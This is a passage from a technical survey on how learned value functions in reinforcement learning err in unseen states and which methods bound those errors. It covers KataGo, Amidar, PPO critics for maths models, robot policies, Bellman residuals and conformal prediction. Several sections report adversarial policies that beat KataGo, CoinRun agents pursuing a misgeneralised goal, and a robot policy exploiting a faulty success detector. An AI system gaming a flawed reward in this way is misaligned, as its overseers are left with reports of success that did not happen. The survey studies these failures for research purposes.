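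Completeness may also hold only approximately. The inherent Bellman error, ε_B, is the largest distance between the update of a function in the class and the nearest function in the class. When the data cover the whole state space, the loss grows in proportion to ε_B. Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, study the more realistic case where the data cover only the policy that the agent wants to match. For linear functions, their pessimistic algorithm falls short of that policy by at most a factor times

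√ε_B + 1/√n,

where n is the number of samples and the factor depends on the coverage, the number of features and the horizon. With ε_B = 0.0001, the first term is 0.01, a hundred times ε_B, and more data don't reduce it.

The square root comes from how the agent picks actions. If it always takes the action with the highest estimate, a change of size ε_B in the features can switch the action and change the outcome completely. Golowich and Moitra add random noise of size σ to the weights that determine the choice. This limits the effect of the mismatch to roughly ε_B/σ but lowers performance by about σ, and the two effects balance when σ is √ε_B. They prove that no algorithm can improve on the square root in general, even with two features and two steps. It remains open whether the square root can be improved when the policy to match is the optimal one.

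### Experiments with pre-trained features

The lower bounds concern tasks built to be difficult, and features from a trained network might avoid the problem. Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues tested this on six standard control tasks. They first trained an agent online, then kept its final policy and the last hidden layer of its value network. The features from this layer can represent the policy's values well, because the network had already used them for that purpose. The researchers then estimated the policy's values from a log, using these features with a new linear output layer.

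The log always contained a million steps by the policy itself, to which they added steps by other policies. Supervised learning would usually tolerate such extra data, but here they made the estimates worse. The table gives the root-mean-square errors of least-squares temporal difference learning, which solves the sampled Bellman equations directly instead of in rounds:

| Steps by a random policy added | Hopper (mean value 321) | Walker2d (mean value 337) |
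|---|---|---|
| none | 2.2 | 13.9 |
| 0.5 million | 9.4 | 32.7 |
| 1 million | 13.2 | 45.6 |
| 2 million | 16.9 | 67.8 |

Errors of this size might be tolerable, but fitted Q-iteration sometimes produced far larger ones. When the extra million steps came from one of four weaker policies, its error exceeded 1,000 in 9 of the 24 combinations of task and policy. In 19 of the 24, the error was larger than the true difference in value between the good policy and the weaker one, so the estimate was too inaccurate to compare them.

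The conditions were favourable because at least a third of each log came from the policy under evaluation, and Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues chose the regularisation strength that gave the smallest true error, which requires access to the environment. The only guarantee they prove without assuming completeness requires the features that the policy under evaluation produces one step ahead to be very similar to those in the data. At γ = 0.99, the average squared size of these one-step-ahead features may exceed that of the features in the data by no more than 2% in any direction.

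The experiments show that features good enough to represent the true values can still amplify errors during bootstrapping. The features were kept fixed, so the results don't establish that a network trained offline from start to finish would fail in the same way.

### Fewer and shorter chains of estimates

Complete coverage doesn't prevent errors from building up over long tasks. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested this with a simulated combination lock. Up to 4,096 states form a line, and in each state one action moves the agent forward while the other sends it back to the start. The data covered the states evenly. They compared one-step Q-learning with a 64-step version, whose target adds up 64 logged rewards before it uses an estimate. In the longest lock, this shortens the chain of estimates between the start and the goal from 4,096 links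 to 64.

Both versions matched their training targets about equally well, but the one-step values were much further from the true values, and the error grew with distance from the goal. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little. On four difficult simulated robot tasks, none of four standard offline methods solved all the tasks, even with a billion transitions. Multi-step targets improved results on many of the tasks, but still no method solved all four.

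Longer targets don't replace missing data. In the corridor, a two-step target that starts at C and ends at A is 0.9² × 2 = 1.62, the same wrong value as before. Also, if the logged actions are poor, their rewards understate what the best policy would collect. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (2026) notes that existing corrections for this need either the probabilities of the logged actions or a policy that picks greedily from a discrete set.

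*Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (Abraham, Shi and Finn, 2026) uses the longer segments as a check on the estimates instead of as a target. On average, the rewards along a logged segment plus the discounted optimal value at its end can't exceed the optimal value at its start, however poor the logged actions were. The method adds a penalty when the estimates violate such inequalities, and it outperformed one-step and multi-step learning on a range of benchmarks. The penalty compares estimates with each other, so it can't detect an error in the estimate at the end of a segment if the data stop there.

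Other methods change which estimates are learned from which. *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (2026) argues that a fixed segment length can obscure important short-range decisions, and lets the length vary. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) builds long-distance estimates out of shorter ones and trains the shorter ones first. In a small world with known true distances, this method had the lowest long-range error of those compared. Training in random order did worse as the horizon grew, because long-range estimates relied on short-range ones that were still inaccurate.

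An agent can also generate the steps with a learned model of the task. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) points out that the weight of the final estimate shrinks exponentially with the length of the rollout, so an overestimate at the end of a long rollout has much less effect. But the model introduces errors at every step, and its predicted rewards and transitions in an unseen state are also extrapolations.

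## How wrong are learned values in unseen states, and what happens to the policy?

To measure a value error, researchers put an agent in a chosen state, let its policy run to the end of the episode, and compare the reward it collects with the predicted value. They have found errors from a few percent to almost the whole range of possible values, and most of the large ones were overestimates. An error harms the policy only if it changes the agent's actions.

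### When a value error changes the agent's choice

Suppose an agent can take action A, worth 5, or action B, worth 4.9. A network that overestimates both by 3 outputs 8 and 7.9, so the agent still picks A and loses nothing. If the output is 0.06 too low for A and 0.06 too high for B, the agent picks B and loses 0.1. If B were worth only 1, the agent would still pick A even if the network overestimated B alone by 3, because 4 is less than 5. Whether the agent picks the better action depends on how the difference between the two errors compares with the gap between the actions' true values.

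Even a uniform error can harm the policy when one of the actions ends the episode, because the value after the end is known to be 0. Suppose finishing a task gives a reward of 1, while carrying on gives no immediate reward and leads to a state worth 0.5. With γ = 0.9, carrying on is worth 0.45. If the network overestimates every unfinished state by 3, carrying on appears to be worth 0.9 × 3.5 = 3.15, so the agent doesn't finish.

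Small losses also add up over many steps. Suppose the agent knows the rewards and transition probabilities, and its estimates V̂ are within ε of the optimal values in every state. It acts greedily, which means that it picks the action with the highest

r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V̂(s′).

The errors in V̂ change this sum by at most γε for each action. The chosen action is therefore at most 2γε worse than the best one, assuming optimal behaviour afterwards. The agent can lose this much again at every later step, so its total loss is at most

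2γε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2γε/(1−γ).

If the network estimates action values directly, its errors are not discounted by a factor of γ, and the bound is 2ε/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, an ε of 0.1 in the state values allows a loss of up to 19.8 out of a possible 100. Once ε exceeds about 0.505, the state-value bound is greater than 100 and no longer rules out any loss.

An agent can lose almost this much. Let γ be 0.9, and suppose the agent can either collect a reward of 0.89 and move to a state with no further reward, or stay where it is for no reward. The true values of the two states are 0.89 and 0, but the estimates are each off by 0.05, at 0.94 for the current state and −0.05 for the other. Staying then appears to be worth 0.9 × 0.94 = 0.846, and collecting appears to be worth 0.89 − 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.845. The agent therefore stays, and because it faces the same choice at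 every step, it never collects the reward. It loses 0.89, just under the bound of 0.9.

### Small changes to a game

Witty and colleagues measured both value errors and lost reward in their 2018 study of Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The player moves along 88 line segments and earns reward the first time it covers each one. Touching any of five enemies ends the game. The agent was a deep Q-network, which estimates the value of each movement from the last four screens and takes the movement with the highest estimate. It used the leading network design of the time and trained for about 50 million actions, always from the same starting position.

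To produce off-policy states, the researchers let the agent play for 100 to 900 steps and then made it take 10 or 20 random actions. They also had it take over partway through games played by humans or other trained agents. To create unreachable states, they wrote a version of Amidar that let them change the board before play began. They removed one to four enemies, moved one enemy along its path, added a line segment, filled in one to four segments, or started the player somewhere else.

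In ordinary play, the value errors were small and spread roughly evenly around zero. In off-policy and unreachable states, the network always overestimated the value. The overestimates were largest, and the agent earned least, with filled segments and random starting positions. In these games the agent mostly stood still and often covered no segment before the game ended. In one example, filling a single segment cut the reward to about a tenth, even though it left the agent slightly closer to completing the level.

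These conditions weren't much harder in themselves. Agents trained with filled segments or random starts from the beginning earned 77% and 90% of the usual reward. (Removing enemies is harder to interpret, because an agent trained under that condition earned only 14%.)

Overestimation is linked to low reward partly because the error is the prediction minus the return. If the network outputs 10 everywhere and the agent's return drops from 10 to 1, the error rises from 0 to 9 even though the prediction hasn't changed. The correlation therefore doesn't show that overestimating a state caused the failure there. But a deep Q-network's policy comes entirely from its action values, so when the agent stands still, the network has assigned a higher value to a poor action than to better ones.

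Witty and colleagues also tried to make the agent more robust. Starting each training game with up to 50 random actions helped most, nearly doubling the total reward from human starts and in all the unreachable conditions. Smaller fully connected layers helped somewhat. Training until the reward stopped rising slightly reduced performance in unfamiliar states. The study covers one game and an old type of network, so its numbers don't predict the errors of current systems.

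### Positions built to defeat a Go program

An opponent can seek out states where a value estimate is wrong. KataGo, a superhuman Go program, combines a network that estimates its chance of winning with a search through future moves. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker to beat it. The attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures it. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games in which KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, but it loses to human amateurs.

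For most of such a game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was typically above 99%. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before KataGo lost the ring. The error in the earlier estimates was close to the largest possible for a prediction between 0 and 1.

Part of KataGo's error may be task-shift error. The opponent's moves are part of the transition probabilities, and KataGo learned its values from self-play, so a position can be worth less against an attacker who knows the trick. But one move before the capture, the ring was probably lost against any competent opponent.

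More search made KataGo's evaluations of the decisive positions more accurate, but it still lost 72% of 50 games when it searched ten million positions per move. A search of that size takes over an hour on good consumer hardware.

KataGo's developers then began a small share of its training games from such positions. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but a retrained one won 47% of its games against a defended version. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested stronger defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They alternated between training the attacker and the defender for nine rounds, which made the defender largely safe against the attackers it had already played. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, still won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move. Replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a vision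 transformer didn't remove the weakness. The extra data corrected the agent's play in the positions it covered, but not in other positions built on the same idea.

### Values of unfinished answers

When a language model solves a maths problem step by step, researchers can treat the problem and the text so far as the state. If the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, the value of an unfinished answer is the probability that the model will complete it correctly. Most unfinished answers are new, but researchers can easily measure their true values by having the model complete the same text many times.

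Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common training method, uses a separate value network called the critic. The critic predicts the outcome but doesn't choose the words. Training makes a word more likely if the result was better than the critic predicted.

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) checked the critic of a 7-billion-parameter model on competition maths problems. They estimated the true value of each unfinished answer by having the model complete it 256 times, which gives a standard error of at most about 0.03. At the start of training, few of the critic's predictions were within 0.05 of this estimate, but the share later rose to 65%. The critic often gave high values to unfinished answers that the model almost never completed correctly.

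The critic was even worse at comparing steps. For most of training, it picked the best of five possible next steps about as often as chance. Yet it looked well trained by a standard measure, explaining 70% to 90% of the variance in outcomes. A critic can do this by telling easy problems from hard ones, which doesn't help it choose between steps in the same problem.

The critic's errors grew as an answer got longer. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble the training data, while later ones vary more and so require generalisation. They then replaced the critic with the average outcome of nine completions and changed nothing else. The 7-billion-parameter model reached PPO's best accuracy in 2.8 times fewer training steps, and a smaller model did so in 9 times fewer, which is good evidence that the critic's errors had held the policy back.

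*TPPO* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) tested whether a critic's predictions rise and fall with the chance of success as an answer's reasoning proceeds. It compared nine points in each answer, using 128 completions per point to estimate the chance of success. The PPO critic got the direction of change right 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last. In one answer, a false claim about the solutions of an equation lowered the chance of success by 0.992, while the critic's prediction rose by 0.036.

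Some of these comparisons are noisy, because the difference between two estimates can have a standard error of about 0.06 and many steps barely change the outcome. But in a separate test with a fixed policy, leaving out the noisiest comparisons raised an ordinary critic's score only from 50.5% to 51.2%.

PPO can still improve a model even when the critic is this poor. In this setting, the training signal is the final reward minus the predicted value. If the prediction is wrong by the same amount for every possible next word, the error cancels out on average and only adds noise. Wang and colleagues' critic, which builds its prediction from a separate contribution at each word, got the direction right 52.7% of the time in the test with a fixed policy, compared with 50.7% for an ordinary critic trained with the same loss. When they used it in training, the average maths score of an 8-billion-parameter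 model rose from 37.5% to 45.9%. This gain is large given that the critic's accuracy on direction was still close to chance, but its estimates also improved in other ways.

### Robots with unfamiliar actions and surroundings

*RoboFQE* (Deng, Shin and colleagues, 2026) estimated the returns of robot policies from recorded trajectories, without running the policies. For each of four groups of simulated tasks, the data consisted of 500 human demonstrations and 250 attempts by partly trained policies. The estimates for trained policies were off by only 2% to 6%.

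They then evaluated a policy that acts at random and never succeeds, so its true value is 0. The method estimated its value at about 0.18 to 0.25 on one group of tasks and 0.36 to 0.55 on two others. These estimates were at least as high as those for the trained policies. The data contained no actions like the random ones, so the network had to extrapolate. Errors also grew when the training data lacked failures. With the human demonstrations alone, the error for trained policies rose to between 19% and 31%.

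Learned values can be too low as well. In another test, Deng and colleagues evaluated a policy on chains of five tasks in a simulated environment that was missing from its training data and from the data for the value estimates:

| Tasks completed in a row | Actual success rate | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 95% |
| 2 | 91% | 82% |
| 3 | 87% | 69% |
| 4 | 82% | 61% |
| 5 | 76% | 54% |

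The policy generalised well, but the estimates became too pessimistic further along the chain. The data contain fewer examples of the states where later tasks begin.

A robot can also perform well while its value estimates are almost useless. The model Cosmos Policy predicts a robot's actions, future camera images and the value of the outcome. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered successful action sequences, ran them in a simulator to see which now failed, and compared Cosmos Policy's values for the successes and failures. The ranking score in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher value than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5.

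| Task group | Failures valued above 0.5 | Successes valued above 0.5 | Ranking score | Robot's own success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 79.1% | 69.5% | 0.497 | 98.4% |
| Spatial | 65.7% | 63.4% | 0.518 | 98.4% |
| Object | 54.6% | 42.6% | 0.464 | 99.8% |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% | 0.3% | 0.479 | 98.0% |

On the last group of tasks, the model assigned low values to almost every success as well as almost every failure, so the low values on failures are not evidence of good failure detection. The robot succeeded despite these low values, probably because the model predicts actions directly and doesn't have to rank them by value. A planner that used these values to choose among action sequences would do little better than one that chose at random.

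Xu and colleagues then trained the model further on altered sequences with known outcomes. The ranking score for the Goal tasks rose to 0.743, but the robot's success rate fell to 94.8%. The same amount of extra training on the original data gave 96.4%, so better values didn't produce a better policy here.

Errors also occur on physical robots. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) compared an existing method's action values with the returns that followed, on stretches where the robot acted poorly before a human stepped in. On five tasks, the average overestimate ranged from 0.019 to 0.114. All these episodes ended in success after human help, so the gap between the values and what the robot would have achieved alone is probably larger.

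Some critics do much better. *CaPtain* (2026) trained one to predict whether a simulated robot would succeed, using the exact physical state of the scene instead of camera images. Its ranking score was 0.970 over 15,000 episodes, and 0.904 among attempts from the same starting state. Its predicted probabilities differed from the actual success rates by 0.006 on average. The episodes came from an earlier version of the same robot policy, so the results show that a critic can be accurate in familiar conditions but don't show that it would stay accurate in unfamiliar ones.

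General-purpose models that judge a robot's progress from video are weak at recognising failures and recoveries. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested such models on 2,792 recordings of 35 tasks. The best overall, Flora, scored 81.4 for tracking progress but only 15.6 for recognising failures and recoveries. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 90.0 and 12.8. The weaknesses persisted when the robot or its surroundings changed. These scores don't measure value errors, because the models estimate how much of a task is complete rather than the expected return of a particular policy.

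### Failures that have another cause

Wrong values explain a failure most directly when the agent uses them to choose its actions, as in Amidar and Go. With PPO, the critic affects the policy only during training, and the policy can be wrong in different ways from the critic.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) gives an example from CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always next to the wall at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. Across 950 images, the critic's values were much higher near the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. So when the coin was elsewhere, the critic still predicted a reward at the wall, where the agent would get none.

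However, the policy wasn't simply following the critic. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent kept moving right and passed through it in all 114 trials, even though the critic's value was highest just before the wall. The policy had learned to move right, not to seek the wall that the critic valued. Correcting the critic after training would therefore not have changed the agent's behaviour.

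There is some evidence that a critic can make a policy generalise worse. *WCM* (2026) reports an experiment in which a robot policy's performance in unfamiliar conditions rose and then fell during training. When the researchers fixed the critic's output at 0 for every image, the policy did better in unfamiliar conditions at a similar level of performance in familiar ones. They say only that the critic may be the cause.

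A policy can also fail because the reward was wrong. *CriticHack* (2026) studied a learned model that judges from images whether a robot has completed its task. In a drawer-opening task, the model reported success in 89% of attempts that failed because the robot handled the wrong object, but in only 73% of real successes. Training on the model's judgements increased both real successes and wrong-object failures, whereas training on the true outcome increased only the successes. Even a perfectly accurate value function would not prevent this, because it would predict the wrong reward.

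Policies that generate actions directly lose performance in unfamiliar conditions too. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) reports that success rates on three simulated tasks fell from 89% to 57%, from 60% to 36% and from 40% to 29%. Drops of this size are therefore not by themselves evidence of a faulty value function. To show that value estimates cause a drop, an experiment has to change them and keep everything else the same, as Kazemnejad and colleagues did.

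### Policies that generalised well

Variety in training often helps a policy in states it could never have reached during training. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour when the coin was moved. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere in the level.

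Weltevrede and colleagues found a similar effect with background colours. Their agent had to reach the centre of a cross-shaped grid from one of four starting points, each with its own colour. Along the shortest paths, the agent can pick the best action from the colour alone, so if it sees mainly those paths, it can learn to rely on colour. An ordinary PPO agent did poorly with a new colour. When the agent explored for a random number of steps before each training episode, it saw every colour in every part of the grid and learned to cope with new colours.

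In all three cases, the added data broke a misleading link between the reward or best action and something irrelevant, such as the coin's position or the background colour. The designers could easily choose the right data because they knew which feature would change. The results don't establish an error bound either, because they concern the agents' behaviour, and a policy can choose well in a new state even when its values are all wrong by the same amount.

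### Overrated states in deployment

An agent that chooses by estimated value tends to visit states it overrates, because the highest estimate is often an overestimate, as in Q-learning. Suppose a delivery robot can take a familiar hallway, which its network correctly values at 5, or an unfamiliar one. If the unfamiliar hallway is worth 0 but the network outputs 6, the robot enters it and loses 5. If it is worth 8 but the network outputs 3, the robot takes the familiar hallway and loses 3. The robot can discover only the first error, because in the second case it never enters the unfamiliar hallway.

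A warning that goes off when the robot's predicted value drops below some level is also unreliable. In the games against the attacker, KataGo's estimate stayed above 99% until it was too late to save the ring, so such a warning would have come too late. In Amidar, the network overestimated most in the games where the agent stood still. A useful warning needs information from outside the value estimate, such as from a separate monitor.

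These errors are hard to find from recorded data before deployment. *Mulligan* (2026) describes an attempt to choose a critic for a real robot that generates several possible actions and takes the one the critic values most. The researchers checked how well each critic separated successful recordings from failed ones and how closely its values matched the returns. These checks didn't reliably identify the critic that would work best on the robot. The recordings contain outcomes only for the actions the robot took, so they can't show whether an alternative would have been better. As in the language-model experiments, a critic could also improve its score by separating easy states from hard ones. The robot succeeded in 36 of 50 attempts with each of the three critics that the researchers went on to test.

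Running the policy in the states of interest avoids this problem, but it covers only the states the tester thinks of. Random test runs can miss a rare failure, just as a log can miss a rarely visited state, and more runs help only for starting states drawn from the same distribution. KataGo's weakness went unnoticed over a vast number of games because neither its training opponents nor its human users built the positions that exposed it. A tester can look for such states by training an attacker, or by searching for states with high predicted values and running the policy from them. A failure shows that the value function is wrong in that state, but a search that finds none leaves the error in the remaining states unknown.

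## Which methods give a checkable bound, and what does each assume?

A proof can cover every state, unlike a search, but it needs a condition that an engineer can check. The methods below differ mainly in what the engineer has to know about states without data.

### The Bellman residual

The Bellman equation offers a test that doesn't require the true values. For a fixed policy π, the Bellman residual of a learned value function is the difference between the two sides of the equation:

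e(s) = V̂(s) − [r(s, π(s)) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, π(s)) V̂(s′)].

The true values have a residual of zero. Subtracting their equation gives

V̂(s) − V(s) = e(s) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, π(s)) [V̂(s′) − V(s′)].

Let D be the worst-case value error and E the largest |e(s)| over all states. The last sum is an average of value errors, so D ≤ E + γD, and therefore

D ≤ E/(1−γ).

In the corridor, the straight line through B and C predicts 0.8 at A and 0.9 at B. With γ = 0.9, the residual is 0.8 − 0.9 × 0.9 = −0.01 at A and zero at B and C, so the worst-case error is at most 0.1. The actual error at A is 0.01. This calculation uses no data from A, but it requires knowing that a step right from A leads to B and gives no reward, which someone could learn from the floor plan but an agent couldn't learn from the log alone.

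*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) proves that the bound can't be improved in general, and that the worst-case error is at least E/(1+γ). At γ = 0.99, a worst-case residual of 1 means the worst-case error could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. The residual depends on the signs of the errors as well as their sizes. If every value is too high by 10, the errors on the two sides of the equation nearly cancel and the residual is only 0.1. If every value is off by 1 in a random direction, the residual averages about 1.

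Missing data cause a worse problem. If the policy can get from a logged state-action pair to an unlogged one, a value function can have zero residual on the whole log and still be wrong by any amount on the logged data. This happened in the earlier Q-learning example when the network output 2 for stepping left from A.

Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues tested how much this matters on five simulated robots. One method minimised the residual on the log directly. The other, fitted Q-evaluation, is fitted Q-iteration for a fixed policy. The logs came from noisy versions of the policy under evaluation. For Humanoid, a simulated walker, the noisiest log gave these results:

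| Method | Mean squared residual | Value error, relative to the average value |
|---|---|---|
| Direct minimisation | 0.07 | 63% |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 484 | 10% |

Fitted Q-evaluation had the smaller value error but the larger residuals on every noisy log. The residual measured on a log therefore can't be used to tell which of two value functions is more accurate. A bound requires limiting the residual in every state the policy can reach.

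### Two-sided bounds from samples

Keeping the sign of the residual solves the cancellation problem. Adamczyk, Tiomkin and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Soft Q-Learning by Bounding*, study a variant of Q-learning that charges the agent for departing from a reference policy. They start from any bounded estimate Q, however poor. Let T(s, a) be its Bellman target, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state according to Q, and let m and M be the smallest and largest values of T − Q over all states and actions. The optimal values then satisfy

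T(s, a) + γm/(1−γ) ≤ Q*(s, a) ≤ T(s, a) + γM/(1−γ).

With γ = 0.9, m = −0.01 and M = 0.02, the optimal value lies between 0.09 below the target and 0.18 above it. If the estimate is 10 too high everywhere, T − Q is −1 everywhere, so m and M are both −1 and both bounds equal the optimal value.

The two extremes must still be taken over the whole space. A sampled version of the theorem assumes that the estimate is Lipschitz and needs a number of samples that grows like (1/ε)^d, where ε is the allowed error in the extremes and d is the total number of state and action dimensions. For ε = 0.1 and d = 10, that is about 10 billion samples. In small mazes, where a computer can check every state, clipping the learned values to the interval sped up learning. For neural networks, Adamczyk and colleagues used the extremes of the current training batch, which is too small a sample to guarantee the bound.

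*UVIP* (Belomestny, Levin and colleagues, 2021) bounds the optimal value using a simulator that can produce next states from any state and action. The value of any policy π is a lower bound, because no policy beats the best one. For the upper bound, the paper considers an agent that sees where each action would lead before choosing, since this foresight can only help.

Suppose a state has two actions and γ = 0.9. Each action gives no reward and leads, independently and with probability 1/2, to a state with value 1, and otherwise to a state with value 0. The optimal value is 0.45. An agent that could see both outcomes before choosing would reach the good state with probability 3/4, which gives an upper bound of 0.675. UVIP tightens this bound by subtracting the luck in each outcome, measured as V^π(s′) minus its average for that action. Luck averages zero for every action, so the bound stays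 valid. If π is optimal, the correction removes the whole benefit of foresight and the bound is 0.45. If π has a value of only 0.5 in the good state, the upper bound is about 0.56 and the lower bound is 0.225. The error of any estimate of the optimal value is then at most its distance to the farther bound.

For a state outside the sample, the upper bound includes an extra term, equal to a Lipschitz constant times the largest distance from any state to its nearest sampled state. In ten dimensions, using ten times as many random sample states reduces that distance by only about a fifth. The theorem also assumes that one step never moves two states further apart when both receive the same random disturbance. Belomestny and colleagues tested the method on CartPole and Acrobot, two small control problems, with sample states from the evaluated policy's own runs. Sampling this way is sensible for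 comparing policies, but it leaves the extra term uncontrolled in the rest of the state space.

### Interpolating between anchor states

The fitting method can also limit extrapolation. *Limiting Extrapolation in Linear Approximate Value Iteration* (Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues, 2019) proposes a method that uses a simulator to estimate values at a fixed set of anchor state-action pairs. For any other pair, it writes that pair's features as a weighted sum of the anchors' features and applies the same weights to the anchors' values. Of all the weights that reproduce the features, it picks those with the smallest sum of absolute values. The largest such sum over all state-action pairs is the amplification factor C.

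In the corridor, if the anchors are B and C and the features are a constant and the cell number, the weights for A are 2 and −1. The prediction is 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8, the same value the straight line gives. The absolute weights add up to 3, so errors of 0.01 at both anchors can become an error of 0.03 at A. If the anchors are A and C instead, the weights for B are 1/2 and 1/2, and errors don't grow.

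Suppose the best linear function is within ε of the optimal values everywhere. The true values at the anchors then differ from that function by at most ε, so their weighted sum differs from it by at most Cε. Adding the function's own error gives a total error of at most (1 + C)ε when the anchor values are exact. In a task with a fixed number of steps, the error bound at each step is this amount plus C times the bound at the next step. For ε = 0.001 and 50 steps, ignoring sampling noise, the error is at most 0.1 when C = 1 and about 2.4 when C = 1.1. The second bound is vacuous if values lie between 0 and 1. In the lower-bound construction of Wang, Foster and Kakade, the special states have weights that add up to √5, the factor by which errors grew there.

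C is 1 whenever every state's features are an average of the anchors' features. If the features vary independently between fixed limits, placing anchors at all the corners of their range achieves this, but ten features require 1,024 anchors and twenty require about a million. In preliminary simulations by Zanette and colleagues, smaller sets of anchors kept C low, and the method stayed stable on some simple problems where least squares diverged with the same features.

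The guarantee extends to unseen states, and C can be computed from the features alone. But ε measures how well a linear function fits the true values in all states, so no amount of data from the anchors can confirm it.

### Pessimism about missing data

An offline agent can avoid relying on values in unseen states by assuming those values are low. Kearns and Singh's reduced model, in which unknown states give no reward, is an extreme form of this. Other methods subtract a penalty that grows as data become scarcer.

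In *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021) use a pessimistic estimate of the starting state's value instead of penalising each state separately. For each candidate policy, they keep the value functions from a class that have a small residual on the log, and take the lowest value that any of them gives the starting state. They then choose the policy with the highest such value.

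Using the corridor log with no step from A, an agent starting in B can compare "always step right" with "always step left". The log fixes the value of the first policy at 0.9. The value of the second depends on the missing step from A, and if rewards are never negative, the lowest value consistent with the log is 0. A pessimistic agent compares these lowest values, so it steps right, unlike the earlier Q-learner. However, it would still step right if a step into L gave a reward of 5, and so would miss the larger reward.

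If the true value function is among those kept, the lowest value they give is a valid lower bound on the policy's return. Xie and colleagues also bound how far the chosen policy falls short of any other policy. Part of this bound shrinks as the dataset grows. The rest comes from states that the other policy visits but the dataset doesn't cover, and it vanishes if the kept value functions agree there. Their analysis assumes at least approximate realizability and completeness.

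For the earlier network class of 2^16,000 functions, with rewards up to 1, γ = 0.9 and a million samples, the formula allows a mean squared residual of up to 154, even before counting the policies. If values stay between 0 and 10, no squared residual can exceed 100, so the condition excludes no functions. A practitioner can use a stricter threshold, but then the theorem no longer ensures that the true function meets it.

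Wu, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Network Approximation for Pessimistic Offline Reinforcement Learning*, analyse ReLU networks directly and allow consecutive log entries to depend on each other. They bound the gap between the learned policy and the ideal solution of the same pessimistic problem. With ten state and action dimensions combined and a smoothness level of 2 (roughly, slopes change at a limited rate), the main term of the error bound falls like n^(−1/7), where n is the amount of data. Halving that term therefore takes 128 times as much data, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the data lie on a lower-dimensional set, the rate depends largely on that set's dimension instead of the full ten.

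The constants in this result grow with the concentrability of the learned policy, so that concentrability must be finite. The theorem bounds an average loss in performance and doesn't limit the network's prediction error in a given unseen state.

### The worst case over a set of transitions

A robust MDP replaces the unknown transition probabilities with a set that should contain them. The robust value of a state is the return that the best policy can secure whichever member of the set turns out to be true. When nature may choose separately for each state and action, it satisfies

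V(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γ · min over p in the set of Σ p(s′) V(s′)].

Suppose steps in the corridor may fail with a probability between 0 and 20% in each cell, leaving the agent in place. With γ = 0.9, the robust (worst-case) values of stepping right are 0.752 at A, 0.857 at B and 0.976 at C. If steps never fail, the value at A is 0.81. The true value at A therefore lies between 0.752 and 0.81, even if the agent has never been there. For example, it is 0.790 if steps fail 20% of the time at B and never fail elsewhere.

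The result depends on the 20% limit, which has to come from knowledge of the floor. If nothing restricts what happens at A, the set must include transitions to a worthless state, and the robust value is 0, which is a correct lower bound but adds no information.

Treating states separately makes the calculation manageable but the bound more pessimistic. For example, a floor may have the same unknown friction everywhere, but the worst-case calculation can use a different friction for every cell. *Robust Successor Features* notes that worst-case analysis treats the environment as an adversary, and that less conservative methods optimise the average over all or part of the set of possible environments. That average can be high even when the value in the actual environment is low, so these methods don't give a lower bound for any particular environment.

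### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns past errors into an interval without any assumption about the network. Collect 99 calibration states that played no part in training, run the policy once from each, and record the difference between the predicted value and the return. Sort the differences and call the 90th smallest q. If a new state comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to take any rank among the 100. With probability at least 90%, its return therefore lies within q of the prediction. (The guarantee concerns a single return, so a task with random outcomes has wider intervals than its average value would need.)

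The distribution usually changes when a robot moves to a new building. If engineers know how much more likely each state has become, they can weight the calibration errors by that ratio. The new state also gets a weight, and its error counts as infinite because nobody has observed it. Suppose 99 calibration states each have weight 1 and the new state has weight w. The new state's share of the total weight is w/(99 + w). If w is above 11, this share exceeds 10% and a 90% interval becomes infinite. A state that could never occur during calibration, such as a blue corridor, always gets an infinite interval.

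Engineers often have to estimate the weights. Coverage can then fall below 90% by an amount that depends on how wrong the weights are. Where there are no calibration states, an estimated finite weight is an extrapolation.

Even with correct weights, the 90% guarantee is an average over states. If wet floors make up 5% of deployment, every prediction on a wet floor can be wrong while the guarantee holds. Choosing by value also raises the chance of encountering a large error. If an agent compares ten new states, each with an independent 10% chance of a large error, at least one of the ten predictions will have a large error about 65% of the time.

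### Verified certificates

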